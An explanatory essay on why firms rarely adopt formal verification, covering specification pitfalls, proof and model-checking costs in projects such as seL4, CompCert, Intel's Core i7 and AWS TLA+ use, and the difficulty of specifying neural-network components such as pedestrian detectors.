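# Why industry rarely uses formal methods, and whether the same barriers apply to verifying AI systems

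## What formal methods are and the reasons firms give for avoiding them

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying, designing and checking software and hardware. An engineer uses a language with exact meaning to describe what a system must do, and then proves that the system does it for every input the description covers. The usual alternative is testing, in which a tester runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Testing can expose faults but cannot show that none remain, because there are nearly always inputs that nobody tried.

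Van Lamsweerde's survey *Formal Specification* (2000) traces the idea behind formal methods to Alan Turing, who observed in the late 1940s that annotating a program with statements about its state at particular points makes it easier to reason about. Floyd, Hoare and Naur turned such annotations into a proof technique in the late 1960s. Most software firms still don't use formal methods. Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* describes their impact on practical development as limited, even for critical systems.

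### Specifications and properties

A formal specification states what a system must do in a language with exact meaning, so even careful English does not qualify. Van Lamsweerde requires the language to have rules for which sentences are well formed, what they mean, and what further information can be inferred from them. The inference rules allow a computer to analyse the specification. A specification consists of properties, each a single statement about the system that can be proved or refuted, such as "the program never reads outside its memory". Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies its specification for every input the specification covers.

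Take a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. "The output is sorted" is too vague to prove. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, an essay by a consultant who teaches specification languages, gives an exact version. A list L is in ascending order if, for any two positions i and j,

i < j implies L[i] ≤ L[j].

Now suppose a program throws its input away and always returns the empty list. The empty list has no two positions, so no pair can break the rule, and the program satisfies the specification for every possible input. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the input's elements, which takes a second property. For every number v,

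occurrences of v in the output = occurrences of v in the input.

The counts matter because if the property required only that every input number appear somewhere in the output, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and still pass. Together, the two properties allow only one output for each input. But both constrain only the output, so a program that runs forever without producing one would not violate them. To rule this out, an engineer adds a third property, that the program always halts.

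Sorting is probably among the easiest things in computing to specify, yet the obvious first attempt, which requires only that the output be in order, accepts a program that always returns an empty list. That specification is unambiguous and consistent, but it isn't what van Lamsweerde calls adequate, because it doesn't state the problem at hand. He thinks writing a correct specification is probably as difficult as writing a correct program.

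### How engineers prove a property

Deductive verification constructs a logical proof that code meets its specification. Wayne sketches such a proof by induction for insertion sort, which takes elements one at a time and puts each into its place in a growing list. A list with one element is in order. If a list of k elements is in order, and the program puts the next element after everything smaller and before everything larger, the list of k + 1 elements is in order too. The whole list is therefore sorted at the end. The same steps prove the property about occurrences, since each insertion adds one element and removes none.

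People make mistakes in proofs like this, and readers miss them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which someone writes a proof and the computer checks every step. These proofs must spell out more than proofs on paper. A mathematician can simply write "by induction" on paper, but in a proof assistant somebody must have formalised induction first, along with facts as plain as a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. Libraries supply many of these. No general procedure can find a proof for every true statement, so people have traditionally written much of each proof by hand.

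SMT solvers, programs that can decide many logical formulas involving arithmetic and data structures, automated part of that labour. A verification tool typically gives the solver the negation of a claim, and the solver checks whether any values make it true. If none do, the claim holds. Wayne dates the turning point to around 2006, when Microsoft Research released Z3, which was easier to use than earlier solvers and became the default choice for automated proving.

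Model checking does not require a written proof. A model checker automatically explores the possible states of a system, or of a simplified model of it, looking for one that violates a property. The user supplies the description and the property, and the checker returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which traces a run of the system step by step to the point where it goes wrong. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) notes that this makes counterexamples very useful for debugging. However, the number of states can be too large to explore easily. In Wayne's illustration, three independent processes of four steps each can interleave in 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650 ways. If each process has five possible starting states, the total passes 4.3 million, even without any interaction between the processes.

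Model checkers are mostly used to check designs, which describe how the parts of a system should interact and usually leave out implementation details, whereas a proof about code covers the program that runs. Formalising a design exposes ambiguities in its requirements. To formalise "all messages are logged", for example, an engineer has to decide whether each message should appear once or at least once, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through writing. Wayne reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services found critical bugs 35 steps deep by writing and checking designs in the specification language TLA+. But most design languages offer no automatic way to generate code from a design or to confirm that existing code follows it, so a programmer can implement a flawless design wrongly and the check will not reveal the error.

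### What a proof rests on

Every proof depends on things that nobody has proved, namely the specification, the model of the machine and environment, and the proof checker. Together these are called the trusted base. The checker is usually the least worrying part, since proof assistants tend to confine the checking to a small core program that experts can examine closely.

Errors in the model of the machine are subtler. The grouping of a sum makes no difference in ordinary arithmetic, but it can in the programming language C++, because its whole numbers have a largest value, INT_MAX. Wayne notes that (−1 + INT_MAX) + 1 gives INT_MAX, while −1 + (INT_MAX + 1) is undefined. Someone who assumes in a proof about C++ that grouping never matters can complete the proof and still ship a broken program.

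Formal verification can also miss errors in the specification. In September 1993, a plane landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and crosswinds tilted it so that it came down on one wheel. The braking system did not register the landing, so the computer-controlled brakes did nothing for nine seconds, and the plane ran off the runway and caught fire. Sommerville recounts that the inquiry found no errors in the program, which had behaved exactly as specified. The specification had omitted this rare kind of landing, so formal verification against it would have passed the software.

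### Where industry uses formal methods

Formal methods have their longest list of successes in rail. EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, highly recommends them for systems at the top safety levels, and manufacturers such as Alstom and Siemens use them in train control. The best-known case is line 14 of the Paris metro, where software controls all the traffic, including driverless trains. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical parts with the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract model and refine it towards code, proving each refinement correct. Van Lamsweerde reports about 100,000 lines of B specification and 87,000 lines of Ada code, with 28,000 lemmas proved automatically. The proofs exposed many errors during development, while Matra's conventional tests found none.

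Avionics certification standards allow formal methods, and ter Beek and colleagues list air-traffic algorithms and an airborne collision avoidance system among the things engineers have verified with theorem provers. Chip makers have a more commercial motive, because they can rarely patch a circuit after shipping it. A single design error in an Intel chipset cost an estimated 700 million dollars. Ter Beek and colleagues estimate that checking of all kinds, formal or not, takes more than half the effort of designing a modern circuit, a much larger share than is typical for software.

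Cloud infrastructure is a more recent use of formal methods. Amazon Web Services has proved memory safety for the first code that runs when its servers start. Its tool Zelkova translates customers' access policies into formulas for SMT solvers to determine every request a policy would allow. By late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it were generating over a billion solver queries a day. Customers don't need to know logic to benefit. One of those services lists its findings, and the customer marks each as intended or not intended.

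These examples show where formal methods work, but not how common they are. Ter Beek and colleagues chose cases from their own experience, in an article that argues for teaching the subject more widely. Wayne's impression is that even most makers of medical devices and aircraft do not use formal methods. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, add that many success stories depended on one academic who pushed hard, built a relationship with a company and adapted the tools to its software.

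### The textbook reasons for low adoption

Cost comes first on most lists of reasons for avoiding formal methods. Sommerville argues that managers decline the risk because they can easily work out what a formal specification will cost but can hardly estimate what it will save. His textbook also reports that specifying a system formally does not seem to raise the total cost of development significantly, but moves spending to the start of the project. Huisman and colleagues say that formalisation may take about 30 percent of project time before anyone writes code, with shorter phases afterwards. A firm racing to release a product must therefore accept an immediate delay without knowing whether the later savings will follow. Published evidence offers little help, since ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods that covers both the financial and the economic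 side, and it concerns railways.

The second common reason is loss of flexibility. Many firms follow agile methods, under which a team builds software in short cycles and revises the requirements as customers react. Formal specification usually belongs to a process in which the team settles the requirements before building anything. Sommerville lists the argument that the two are incompatible, which looks too strong. Huisman and colleagues see no obstacle to making specification one of the tasks in an agile cycle. Wayne doubts that agile explains much, because the people he meets who reject agile reject formal methods about as often as its supporters do. He also observes that some requirements stay the same while everything else changes. No customer wants the program to crash or have security holes, and a team can prove the absence of such flaws without knowing what the final product will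 look like. Van Lamsweerde makes a milder point that does seem right, which is that requirements keep evolving and specification methods should give more help in managing the changes.

The mathematical difficulty of formal methods is partly a staffing problem. Many techniques demand expertise in logic, methods of analysis and the inner workings of the tools, and van Lamsweerde blames the scarcity of that expertise for their limited use in industry. Sommerville adds that engineers without the training are reluctant to propose something they could not carry out. Hiring more logicians would not solve a second problem, which is checking that the specification describes what the client wants. The people who understand what the system is for, such as doctors or railway signallers, generally cannot read a formal specification, and the engineers who can read it may not understand medicine or signalling.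 There may therefore be nobody on a project who can do the check.

The remaining complaint is that formal methods cover only some of a system's properties. According to van Lamsweerde, most techniques deal with functional properties, meaning what a system does, and leave out qualities such as performance, confidentiality, maintainability and running costs, with timing the main exception. Formal methods are particularly weak on user interfaces, according to the web chapter on formal specification that accompanies Sommerville's textbook. A requirement such as "the user can tell what to do next" has no obvious translation into logic. Huisman and colleagues, however, count user interfaces among the areas where formal methods have had some success.

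Another reason is the tools, which report problems without suggesting their causes. Many are research prototypes that no one maintains professionally, and they fit badly with the software a firm already uses to build and track its products. Sommerville also doubts that current approaches scale to very large systems.

Sommerville's and van Lamsweerde's lists predate much of today's automation, so their claims about tools and scale are more likely to be out of date than their claims about readers and stakeholders. Sommerville also qualifies his list by saying that formal methods can be cost-effective when a firm restricts them to the critical parts of a larger system, which engineers identify while designing its architecture. Several projects have used them this way. On this account, the typical firm that avoids formal methods may have judged correctly that little of its software is critical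 enough to justify them.

### Learned components and three views of the barriers

All of this concerns software that people write. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples, and no line of the result corresponds to a rule that an engineer chose and could check against an intention. An engineer can specify the code that does the network's arithmetic and prove it correct, but the proof would not show whether the network gives the right answers. Wayne's example is a program that should distinguish parks from birds. One could explain the task to a person with a pile of pictures, but the pictures are only instances and do not capture the distinction. Adding one property repaired the bad specification for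 sorting, but nobody knows what property is missing for parks and birds. Developers often train a network precisely because they cannot write the rule down.

Whether the old barriers also apply to AI systems depends on which of them matter most. One view is that firms use proof only on critical components because it is expensive and few people have the expertise. Sommerville, for example, remarks that a firm may limit formal specification to such components because of its expense. Hall is more optimistic about cost. He dismisses the hope of zero-defect software as nonsense but maintains that formal methods demonstrably help firms to develop software with very few defects cost-effectively. If cost and expertise are nevertheless the main barriers, AI systems face the same problem of cost. A second view is that the main obstacle is specifying what the system should do. Rozier (2016), writing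 about aerospace and other autonomous systems, calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking them, and cheaper proofs alone would not make it easier. A third view is that AI will remove the barriers, for AI systems as well as ordinary software, because machines that write proofs can supply the labour and expertise that firms lack.

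## The view that cost and expertise confine proof to critical components

On the economic view, firms avoid proof because it costs them more than the bugs it would remove. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, a short essay by a computer scientist, puts this in terms of expected costs. Suppose a component has n lines of code, proof costs c per line, and the bugs that survive ordinary testing would cost the firm B on average. Proof then pays only if

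c × n < B.

The cost of a proof grows with the size of the program, but a firm weighs that cost only against its own losses from bugs. Kleppmann points out that bugs mostly hurt users instead. A firm can therefore be right, from its own point of view, to skip a proof that would be worth the cost once users' losses are counted.

### What the landmark proofs cost

The best evidence about c comes from a few large proofs that researchers wrote by hand. The most famous concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and lets other programs communicate. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the group that built the kernel, gives 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof took about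 20 person-years, so the ratios are

200,000 / 8,700 ≈ 23 lines of proof per line of code,

8,700 / 20 = 435 lines of code per person-year.

Assuming a person-year of expert work costs $200,000, each line costs about $460. At that rate, proving a million-line product would cost about $460 million and take 2,300 person-years. The cost per proved line is slightly higher, because the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines.

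The developers report a lower figure. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) put the kernel and its proof together at $362 a line, which implies roughly $139,000 per person-year. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into proof about seL4 itself. Much of the 11 went into invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every call to the kernel, such as that a reference to a thread always points to a thread. Because other people can reuse the tools, Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel would now take 8 person-years to write and verify, or $127 a line. That is about twice what a standard cost model predicts for building the same kernel conventionally, with no assurance.

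They also compare the proof's cost with that of certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, certification at the second-highest level costs $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb, and it gives less assurance than the proof does. A buyer who needs this much assurance would find proof cheap. Besides its claim about cost, the economic view must therefore assume that few buyers want so much assurance at anything like these prices.

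Two other projects took less effort per line. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code, with a proof that the translation never changes what a program does. An early count put the project at 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and about three person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines and four person-years. In the IronFleet project, a Microsoft team built and verified two distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Wayne reports that the team produced 5,000 lines of code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day.

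| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof per line of code | Lines of code per person-year | Cost per line at $200,000 a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 23 | 435 | $460 |
| IronFleet | 5,000 | 8 | 1,350 | $150 |
| CompCert (early count) | 5,900 | 6 | 2,000 | $100 |

The comparison is rough. The CompCert row classes the 14 percent of the Coq text that defines the compiler's algorithms as code and the rest as proof. The seL4 row excludes the effort of writing the kernel, while the other two rows include programming effort.

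All three teams produced between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of proof per person-year. Lines in different proof languages are hardly the same unit, but the savings seem to have come from needing less proof, not from writing it much faster. IronFleet's tools passed many steps to an SMT solver. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, so they didn't have to reason about a C program. Even at $100 a line, a million-line product would cost $100 million, and it isn't clear that the rate would hold at that size. A new feature in seL4 had to preserve invariants across the whole kernel, so parts that interact make each other more expensive to verify.

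More money would not quickly solve the shortage of experts either. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. If 300 of them did nothing else, they would need more than seven years to verify the million-line product at the seL4 rate. Wayne notes that these experts must know the program and the field it serves, as well as the logic and the proof tool.

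### Why the last errors cost the most

A firm with enough money and experts would still have to compare proof with cheaper ways of removing bugs. Wayne treats correctness as a spectrum. He argues that software that is 90, 95 or 99 percent correct is good enough in most cases, and that moving from 90 to 99 is much easier than moving from 99 to 100. Nobody measures "percent correct", but the argument holds as long as cheaper methods remove most of the bugs first. Wayne notes that slightly more thorough testing could have prevented the vast majority of outages in distributed systems.

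Wayne's main example is Cleanroom, a way of developing software that relies on comprehensive documentation, careful analysis of program flow, and extensive code review. Its users write no formal proofs and don't run unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Wayne reports that Cleanroom, done properly, leaves fewer than one bug per 1,000 lines in the finished product, and that teams using it deliver at least as quickly as others. He takes most of these figures from a single book and advises readers to be sceptical of them.

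If these figures are roughly right, proof is an expensive way to remove bugs. At $460 a line, proving code that contains one bug per 1,000 lines costs $460,000 for each bug removed, even if the proof catches every one. The seL4 team spent much less per bug. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification then found another 144. Dividing $4 million, the cost of 20 person-years, by 144 gives about $28,000 a bug, or less counting the design errors that the proof also exposed. The seL4 code had seen only light use by then, so many bugs remained. On code that careful reviewers had already cleaned, the same technique would cost about 16 times as much per bug.

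An average like this doesn't show how serious the worst bugs are. One of the remaining bugs may let an attacker take over the machine, and half a million dollars would be a low price for removing it. Wayne accepts that full proof is sometimes necessary but calls it a waste of money for most of the industry.

He looks more favourably on proving only some properties. An engineer might prove that a sorting program always finishes and never writes outside its memory, without proving that it sorts. The designers of the programming language Rust built memory-safety checks into it, so programmers get that guarantee without writing a proof. The cost of verification depends on the property as well as the component, and for a few common properties it can be close to zero for each new program.

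### Why clients turn proof down

The timing of a project's benefits also matters. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an essay by a researcher at Galois, a company that does formal methods projects for clients, describes years of sales calls, most of which ended without a suitable project. A proof begins with definitions and smaller lemmas, and nearly all of the benefit comes with the main theorem at the end. When a client asks what a given budget would buy, the answer may be just some definitions. The researcher then proposes four times the time and eight times the money, and the client usually doesn't call back. Testing is much easier to sell in instalments, because a few tests find some bugs and a few more tests find more.

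Nobody can predict the cost of a proof very well. Galois verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library for a fixed set of key sizes, and then for keys of any size. The two theorems looked very similar, but proving the second took nearly as much work as proving the first. A few tricky lines of code often take most of the effort, and engineers can rarely tell in advance which lines.

Many developers also see almost no value in having fewer bugs, because their plans already allow for bugs. The Galois researcher was surprised to find this attitude among makers of high-assurance systems. One such company believed its product was already more reliable than its competitor's and did not expect further improvement to win sales. It did care about compliance testing, because it could not sell the product without millions of tests, which its engineers had to write largely by hand.

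A sensible client will therefore exhaust code review, testing and other cheap methods before considering proof. Amazon's cryptographic library fits this pattern, since its code descended from older libraries that people had analysed and audited for many years. The researcher calls this approach "gold plating" and thinks it restricts the market to a tiny number of security-critical components at the most cautious and best-funded organisations. seL4 and CompCert don't contradict this, because research funding paid for both. This is one seller's experience, but the people on those calls had shown some interest in formal methods, and firms that never call probably value proof even less.

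Weapons makers are often no exception, for reasons Richards explains in *Formal Methods at Scale*, a position paper from the US defence research agency DARPA. The government pays a contractor to develop a system and then lets it sell the units at a reasonable profit. A new design method therefore has to earn back its cost during development, because the contractor gains nothing from savings later in the system's life. The method also has to be a better use of the money than alternatives such as research into a new capability. Contractors also compete on their engineering processes, so they are nervous about overhauling them to adopt formal methods.

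Richards also explains why, as Sommerville observed, managers can hardly estimate what a formal specification will save. Fixing a flaw in a fielded system costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing one caught at the earliest stage, but once engineers have removed a flaw early, nobody can find out whether its later cost would have been immense or negligible. In defence, formal methods have spread mainly where managers can count the savings, as with tools that generate test cases automatically and save a known number of labour hours. For Kleppmann, B is usually too small to justify proof, whereas Richards allows that B may be large and that firms decline to use proof anyway because they can't measure B.

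### How a division bug changed Intel's calculation

In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. The chip used a lookup table to divide, and Intel said an error in a script had left five entries out of the table. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a close study of the circuitry, the designers left out 16 entries because they made a mathematical mistake in defining the table, and five of those omissions cause the wrong answers.

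Intel considered the flaw an extremely minor technical problem. But after weeks of criticism and mockery, Intel (1994) announced on 20 December that it would exchange the chip of any concerned owner. In its *1994* annual report, Intel recorded a pretax charge of $475 million and explained that personal computers had become a consumer product, whose buyers expected more than earlier customers had. Public reaction therefore strongly affected the size of B, whatever the flaw's technical importance.

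Formal verification of arithmetic circuits has been a focus at Intel since the division bug, according to two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of the circuits that execute instructions had by then been standard in virtually all of Intel's Core processor projects for two decades.

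The Core i7 project gives the clearest picture of what this required. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report on the part of the chip that carries out its computations, which handles more than 2,700 kinds of low-level instruction. They ran the circuit on symbols that stand for every possible value at once, a technique called symbolic simulation. Ordinary testing cannot come close to this coverage, because an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and trying one per clock cycle on a finished chip would take more than 10³¹ years. The engineers dropped one major kind of testing, in which testers list interesting scenarios and try to trigger them all. Three bugs from this part of the processor reached the first chips, fewer than from any other major part.

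The work took about 20 person-years, the same as the seL4 proof, or $4 million at the assumed rate. That spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of another $475 million loss by about 0.8 percentage points. The actual added expense was smaller, because verification replaced most of the testing and the team was about as large as a typical testing team, perhaps slightly larger.

Proof had looked much less attractive at Intel while engineers added it on top of full testing. Testing found most of the bugs and got most of the credit. A little verification then found nothing new, and thorough verification found only a few more bugs, in obscure parts of the design. Managers saw a low return and paid for proof only where a missed bug would be very visible and costly. Wayne's marginal argument thus held even at a company that had the experts and had already suffered the loss.

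By the time of the Core i7, Intel had reusable code, methods that worked on known kinds of problem, and experienced staff from earlier projects. Kaivola and colleagues doubt that formal verification can succeed on schedule when engineers must solve research problems along the way. Intel's cost per project fell because the company had kept paying for proof when it was expensive, and few firms have had a $475 million loss to motivate them to do that. The engineers could also base their specifications of the instructions on two volumes of written descriptions. Even so, wrong specifications accounted for three of the five bugs that the verifiers missed before or after the first chips were made. The case shows that a high enough cost of failure can lead a company to use proof in a commercial product, but specification was easier in this field than usual.

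### Evidence that formal methods can pay for themselves

Some practitioners think the economic view rests on a wrong estimate of costs and benefits. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, Hall complains that formal methods are confined to a "ghetto" of critical parts of critical systems. He would extend them to banks, cars, telecommunications and household appliances, though not to fast-moving software such as web pages. His earlier *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990) lists as myths the beliefs that formal methods raise the cost of development and that only highly critical systems benefit from them.

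Hall considers errors in requirements the most common kind, and they become more expensive to fix the later someone finds them. Writing a formal specification exposes such errors before coding starts. In one project, engineers found and removed 57 specification errors while designing the system's architecture, and only one survived into operation. That project used Correctness by Construction, in which engineers use the most exact notation they can at each stage and check each product before moving on. The British firm Praxis routinely gives a warranty on software it develops this way. Hall maintains that the cost is no higher than for conventional development of lower quality, and cites a study in which proof found more errors than unit testing, and more economically.

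These results come from projects by specialists in the method, and nobody built the same systems without it for comparison. Hall also agrees with more of the economic view than his conclusions suggest. He argues mainly for specification and early checking. He writes that only "a small priesthood" can do proofs, that complete analysis of large specifications is infeasible, and that proving programs correct addresses the least important part of the process.

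Amazon's experience is harder to dismiss, because the company adopted formal methods for its own use. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by its engineers, reports that seven teams were using the specification language TLA+ and that engineers had applied it to 10 large systems. Engineers at every level, including new ones, learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some by working on it in their evenings and weekends.

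One engineer wrote a detailed specification of the replication and recovery mechanisms in DynamoDB, a database service, within a couple of weeks of starting to learn the language. Model checking on a cluster of 10 machines then exposed the bug that takes at least 35 steps to appear, a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed it, and the engineer was convinced that more of them would not have found it. He thought the formal work had taken less time than the informal proofs he had written earlier. Amazon's engineers also used their specifications to make systems faster, for example by removing locks they would not otherwise have dared to remove.

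A decade later, Amazon was still using TLA+. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes it alongside P, another language for modelling systems, and less formal methods such as deliberately injecting faults during tests. In *Scaling Correctness*, a podcast episode from Antithesis, which sells testing tools, Brooker says that early investment in correctness also speeds up delivery. The Amazon engineers are enthusiasts and give no figures for money saved, but more than ten years of continued use is decent evidence that the company thinks TLA+ is worth the money.

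It is less clear how far this applies to other firms. By about 2013, Amazon's storage service was handling 1.1 million requests a second at peak. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance per request happens roughly every ten and a half days, so Amazon has to care about failures that a smaller firm might never see. The engineers also checked designs but did not prove that the code followed them. They knew of no feasible way to model some serious problems, such as a brief slowdown that makes clients repeat their requests and so overloads the servers further.

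Even with those limits, the low cost of design checking counts against the economic view. If an engineer can learn the method in three weeks, cost can hardly explain why most firms have never tried it. Wayne calls code verification a technical problem and design verification a social one, because programmers "just don't see the point". They assume that their diagrams and tests are enough, and they distrust any document that can fall out of step with the code.

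The economic view is much more convincing about complete proofs of code than about formal methods in general. A defender of this view could answer that the typical firm would prevent few losses by checking its designs, and may be right to skip it. But the engineer who introduced TLA+ at Amazon had not worked out the costs when he first ignored formal methods. He shared the common belief that they suited only tiny problems and gave a poor return, and he changed his mind after reading that a researcher had used them to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected protocol for distributed systems.

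### What the view predicts for AI systems

If the economic view holds for AI, developers will prove a component correct only if it is small, stable and costly when it fails. Each line of code adds to the cost of a proof, and changing the code can force engineers to redo part of the proof. Likely candidates include the code that decides which files an AI system may open and the cryptographic code that protects a company's models from theft. A training script that researchers rewrite every week would not qualify, nor would a chat window whose faults are cheap to fix. The cost per line does not apply to a neural network, but its developers would still have to weigh the cost of any proof against the losses it might prevent.

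More software should become worth proving if proofs get cheaper or bugs cost developers more. Suppose an ordinary product has one bug per 1,000 lines and each bug costs its developer $5,000 on average. Proof would then be worth at most $5 a line, so its cost would have to fall about 90-fold from the seL4 rate, or 20-fold from CompCert's. It wouldn't have to fall as far if a law made developers pay for their users' losses, because each bug would then cost them more. If machines can write proofs for $5 a line, firms should start to verify ordinary software, including most of the code around AI models. If the price falls that far and they still don't, cost and expertise were not the main barriers.

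## The view that the obstacle is saying what the system should do

Someone has to tell a verification tool what to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The tool then determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If machines could write proofs for $5 a line, a firm would still need Φ. On the specification view, nobody can write a Φ that captures what users want from most software, so even free proofs would not help the firm much. If this is right, cheap proofs should spread through compilers, databases and cryptographic code, but not reach most products.

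Three observations support the view. Clients find out what they want by trying working versions. There is no agreed formula for qualities such as clarity, convenience and appearance. Developers train a neural network when they cannot write the rule themselves.

### Requirements that clients discover

In 1980 Meir Lehman classified programs by how they relate to a specification (summarised in Expressions of Change, *Lehman's SPE-classfication*, 2017). An S-type program, such as a sorting routine, has a formal specification that defines what it does. An E-type program, such as a hospital's booking system, mechanises a human or social activity and operates as part of it. Once hospital staff start using the booking system, they book appointments differently and then want it to do other things.

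Most of the landmark proofs concern software near the S-type end. Wayne observes that many recent successes in verifying code have come where it is obvious how to express what people want. The specification for the compiler CompCert, for example, is roughly that it never miscompiles a program. A hospital can't describe what it wants from its software in a sentence like that. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a 1982 paper, argued that the two processes have to be intertwined, and so opposed the advice to finish specifying before implementation begins. Wayne caricatures the danger as a firm proving that its code sorts a list and then learning that the customer wanted a soup delivery service.

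Small requests can have the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article by a Microsoft researcher, gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. Lahiri specifies the second reading with two conditions: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. These conditions settle the ambiguity, but 1, 1, 3, 4 also satisfies them, because neither limits how often a number may occur in the output. An engineer could fix that with one more condition, but Lahiri points out that only the user can settle which reading was meant.

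Users can sometimes decide what a program should do before it is finished. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped build, uses a language model to generate several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a given output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has decided that the result should not repeat elements. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it. However, the tasks were small benchmark problems, and Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

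Wayne responds to the argument from discovery by saying that having to discover requirements delays the value of formal methods but does not remove it. After a few iterations, a firm presumably has an idea of what its customer wants and can start verifying. Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that whether a team starts with a specification or a prototype may matter less than either side thinks. They propose that both methods have a good record because the implementation is then the second time the team thinks carefully about the problem. If so, writing a specification can provide some of the benefit of a prototype. The argument from discovery is convincing mainly for products whose requirements never settle, where the question is whether proofs can be updated as fast as the requirements change.

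### Qualities without a formula

Waiting does not help if a requirement cannot be stated exactly even after everyone agrees on it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. The database is like the engine because engineers have given both a simple interface and can say what they must do. The user interface is like the seat, whose designers work from general guidelines, customers' demands and aesthetic choices but have no mathematical formula.

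A property of a database is easy to write. If the database confirms that it has stored a value under some key, every later read of that key returns the value until someone stores another. For a page where patients book appointments, a designer can require that every button exceed a certain size, that text contrast with its background by a given ratio, and that no booking take more than four steps. A tool could check all of this, and the page could still baffle patients because its buttons are confusingly worded. More rules would help, as they did with the sorting program, but sorting needed only three properties, and nobody can tell when the list for the booking page is complete.

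Keles concludes that one can always state some correct attributes of such software but no uniform notion of its correctness, and calls verifying it as a whole hopeless. The essay also asks people to say which properties they have proved, and of what, instead of calling software "formally verified". This matters more now that AI produces proofs in bulk, because readers could once assume that researchers had not spent years proving something trivial.

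People can judge an interface without a formula for what makes it good, and Keles counts interfaces among the things that humans find easy to check. The lack of a formula rules out proving that an interface is good, but not testing it usefully. Developers can also still prove properties of the layers beneath the interface. For example, a clinic can have a confusing booking page on top of a database that provably never loses a booking.

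### Components that people build from examples

Wayne thinks the deeper trouble is that people think of their requirements in human terms and not in mathematical ones. For the program that should tell parks from birds, the logical form of the specification is trivial. For every picture x,

if x shows a bird, then f(x) = "bird",

and likewise for parks. The hard part is "shows a bird". To a program, a colour photograph of a million pixels is a list of three million numbers, each from 0 to 255. The number of possible lists is 256 to the power of three million, which has more than seven million digits. The specification has to sort all of them using only facts about the numbers. An engineer who defined birds by their feathers and beaks would then have to define how feathers and beaks look in pixels. It isn't even clear what the right answer is for a photograph of a duck on a park pond.

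Car makers find it hard to specify what counts as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats the unambiguous definition of a pedestrian as an open issue and quotes a dictionary's "a person going on foot". Read literally, that leaves out someone in a wheelchair, whom the car must also avoid. "Person" is closer to the intent but doesn't specify which pixels show one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the requirement that each box the detector draws be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This looks exact, but an engineer can check it only after somebody has marked where the pedestrian is.

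Salay and Czarnecki argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) that training examples do not replace a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain too few of them. Training also does not verify the network, because it fits the network to those same examples.

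ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, recommends verification and testing methods for each level of risk. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of these methods still applies without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. The share was only 50 percent for verification and 52 percent for testing, even if engineers can read the component's logic, which they generally can't with a neural network. So a missing specification limits ordinary testing about as much as it limits verification, and a firm that gave up on proof would still have the problem.

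One response is to let a second network supply the missing concept. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a "specification network" that developers have trained to recognise, say, stop signs stands in for the definition. If f is the network that steers the car and g is the specification network, the property becomes

if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both f and g are well-defined functions, so the property is exact, and a regulator could publish g as a reference. The proof would show that the car brakes whenever g detects a sign, but it would not cover signs that g misses.

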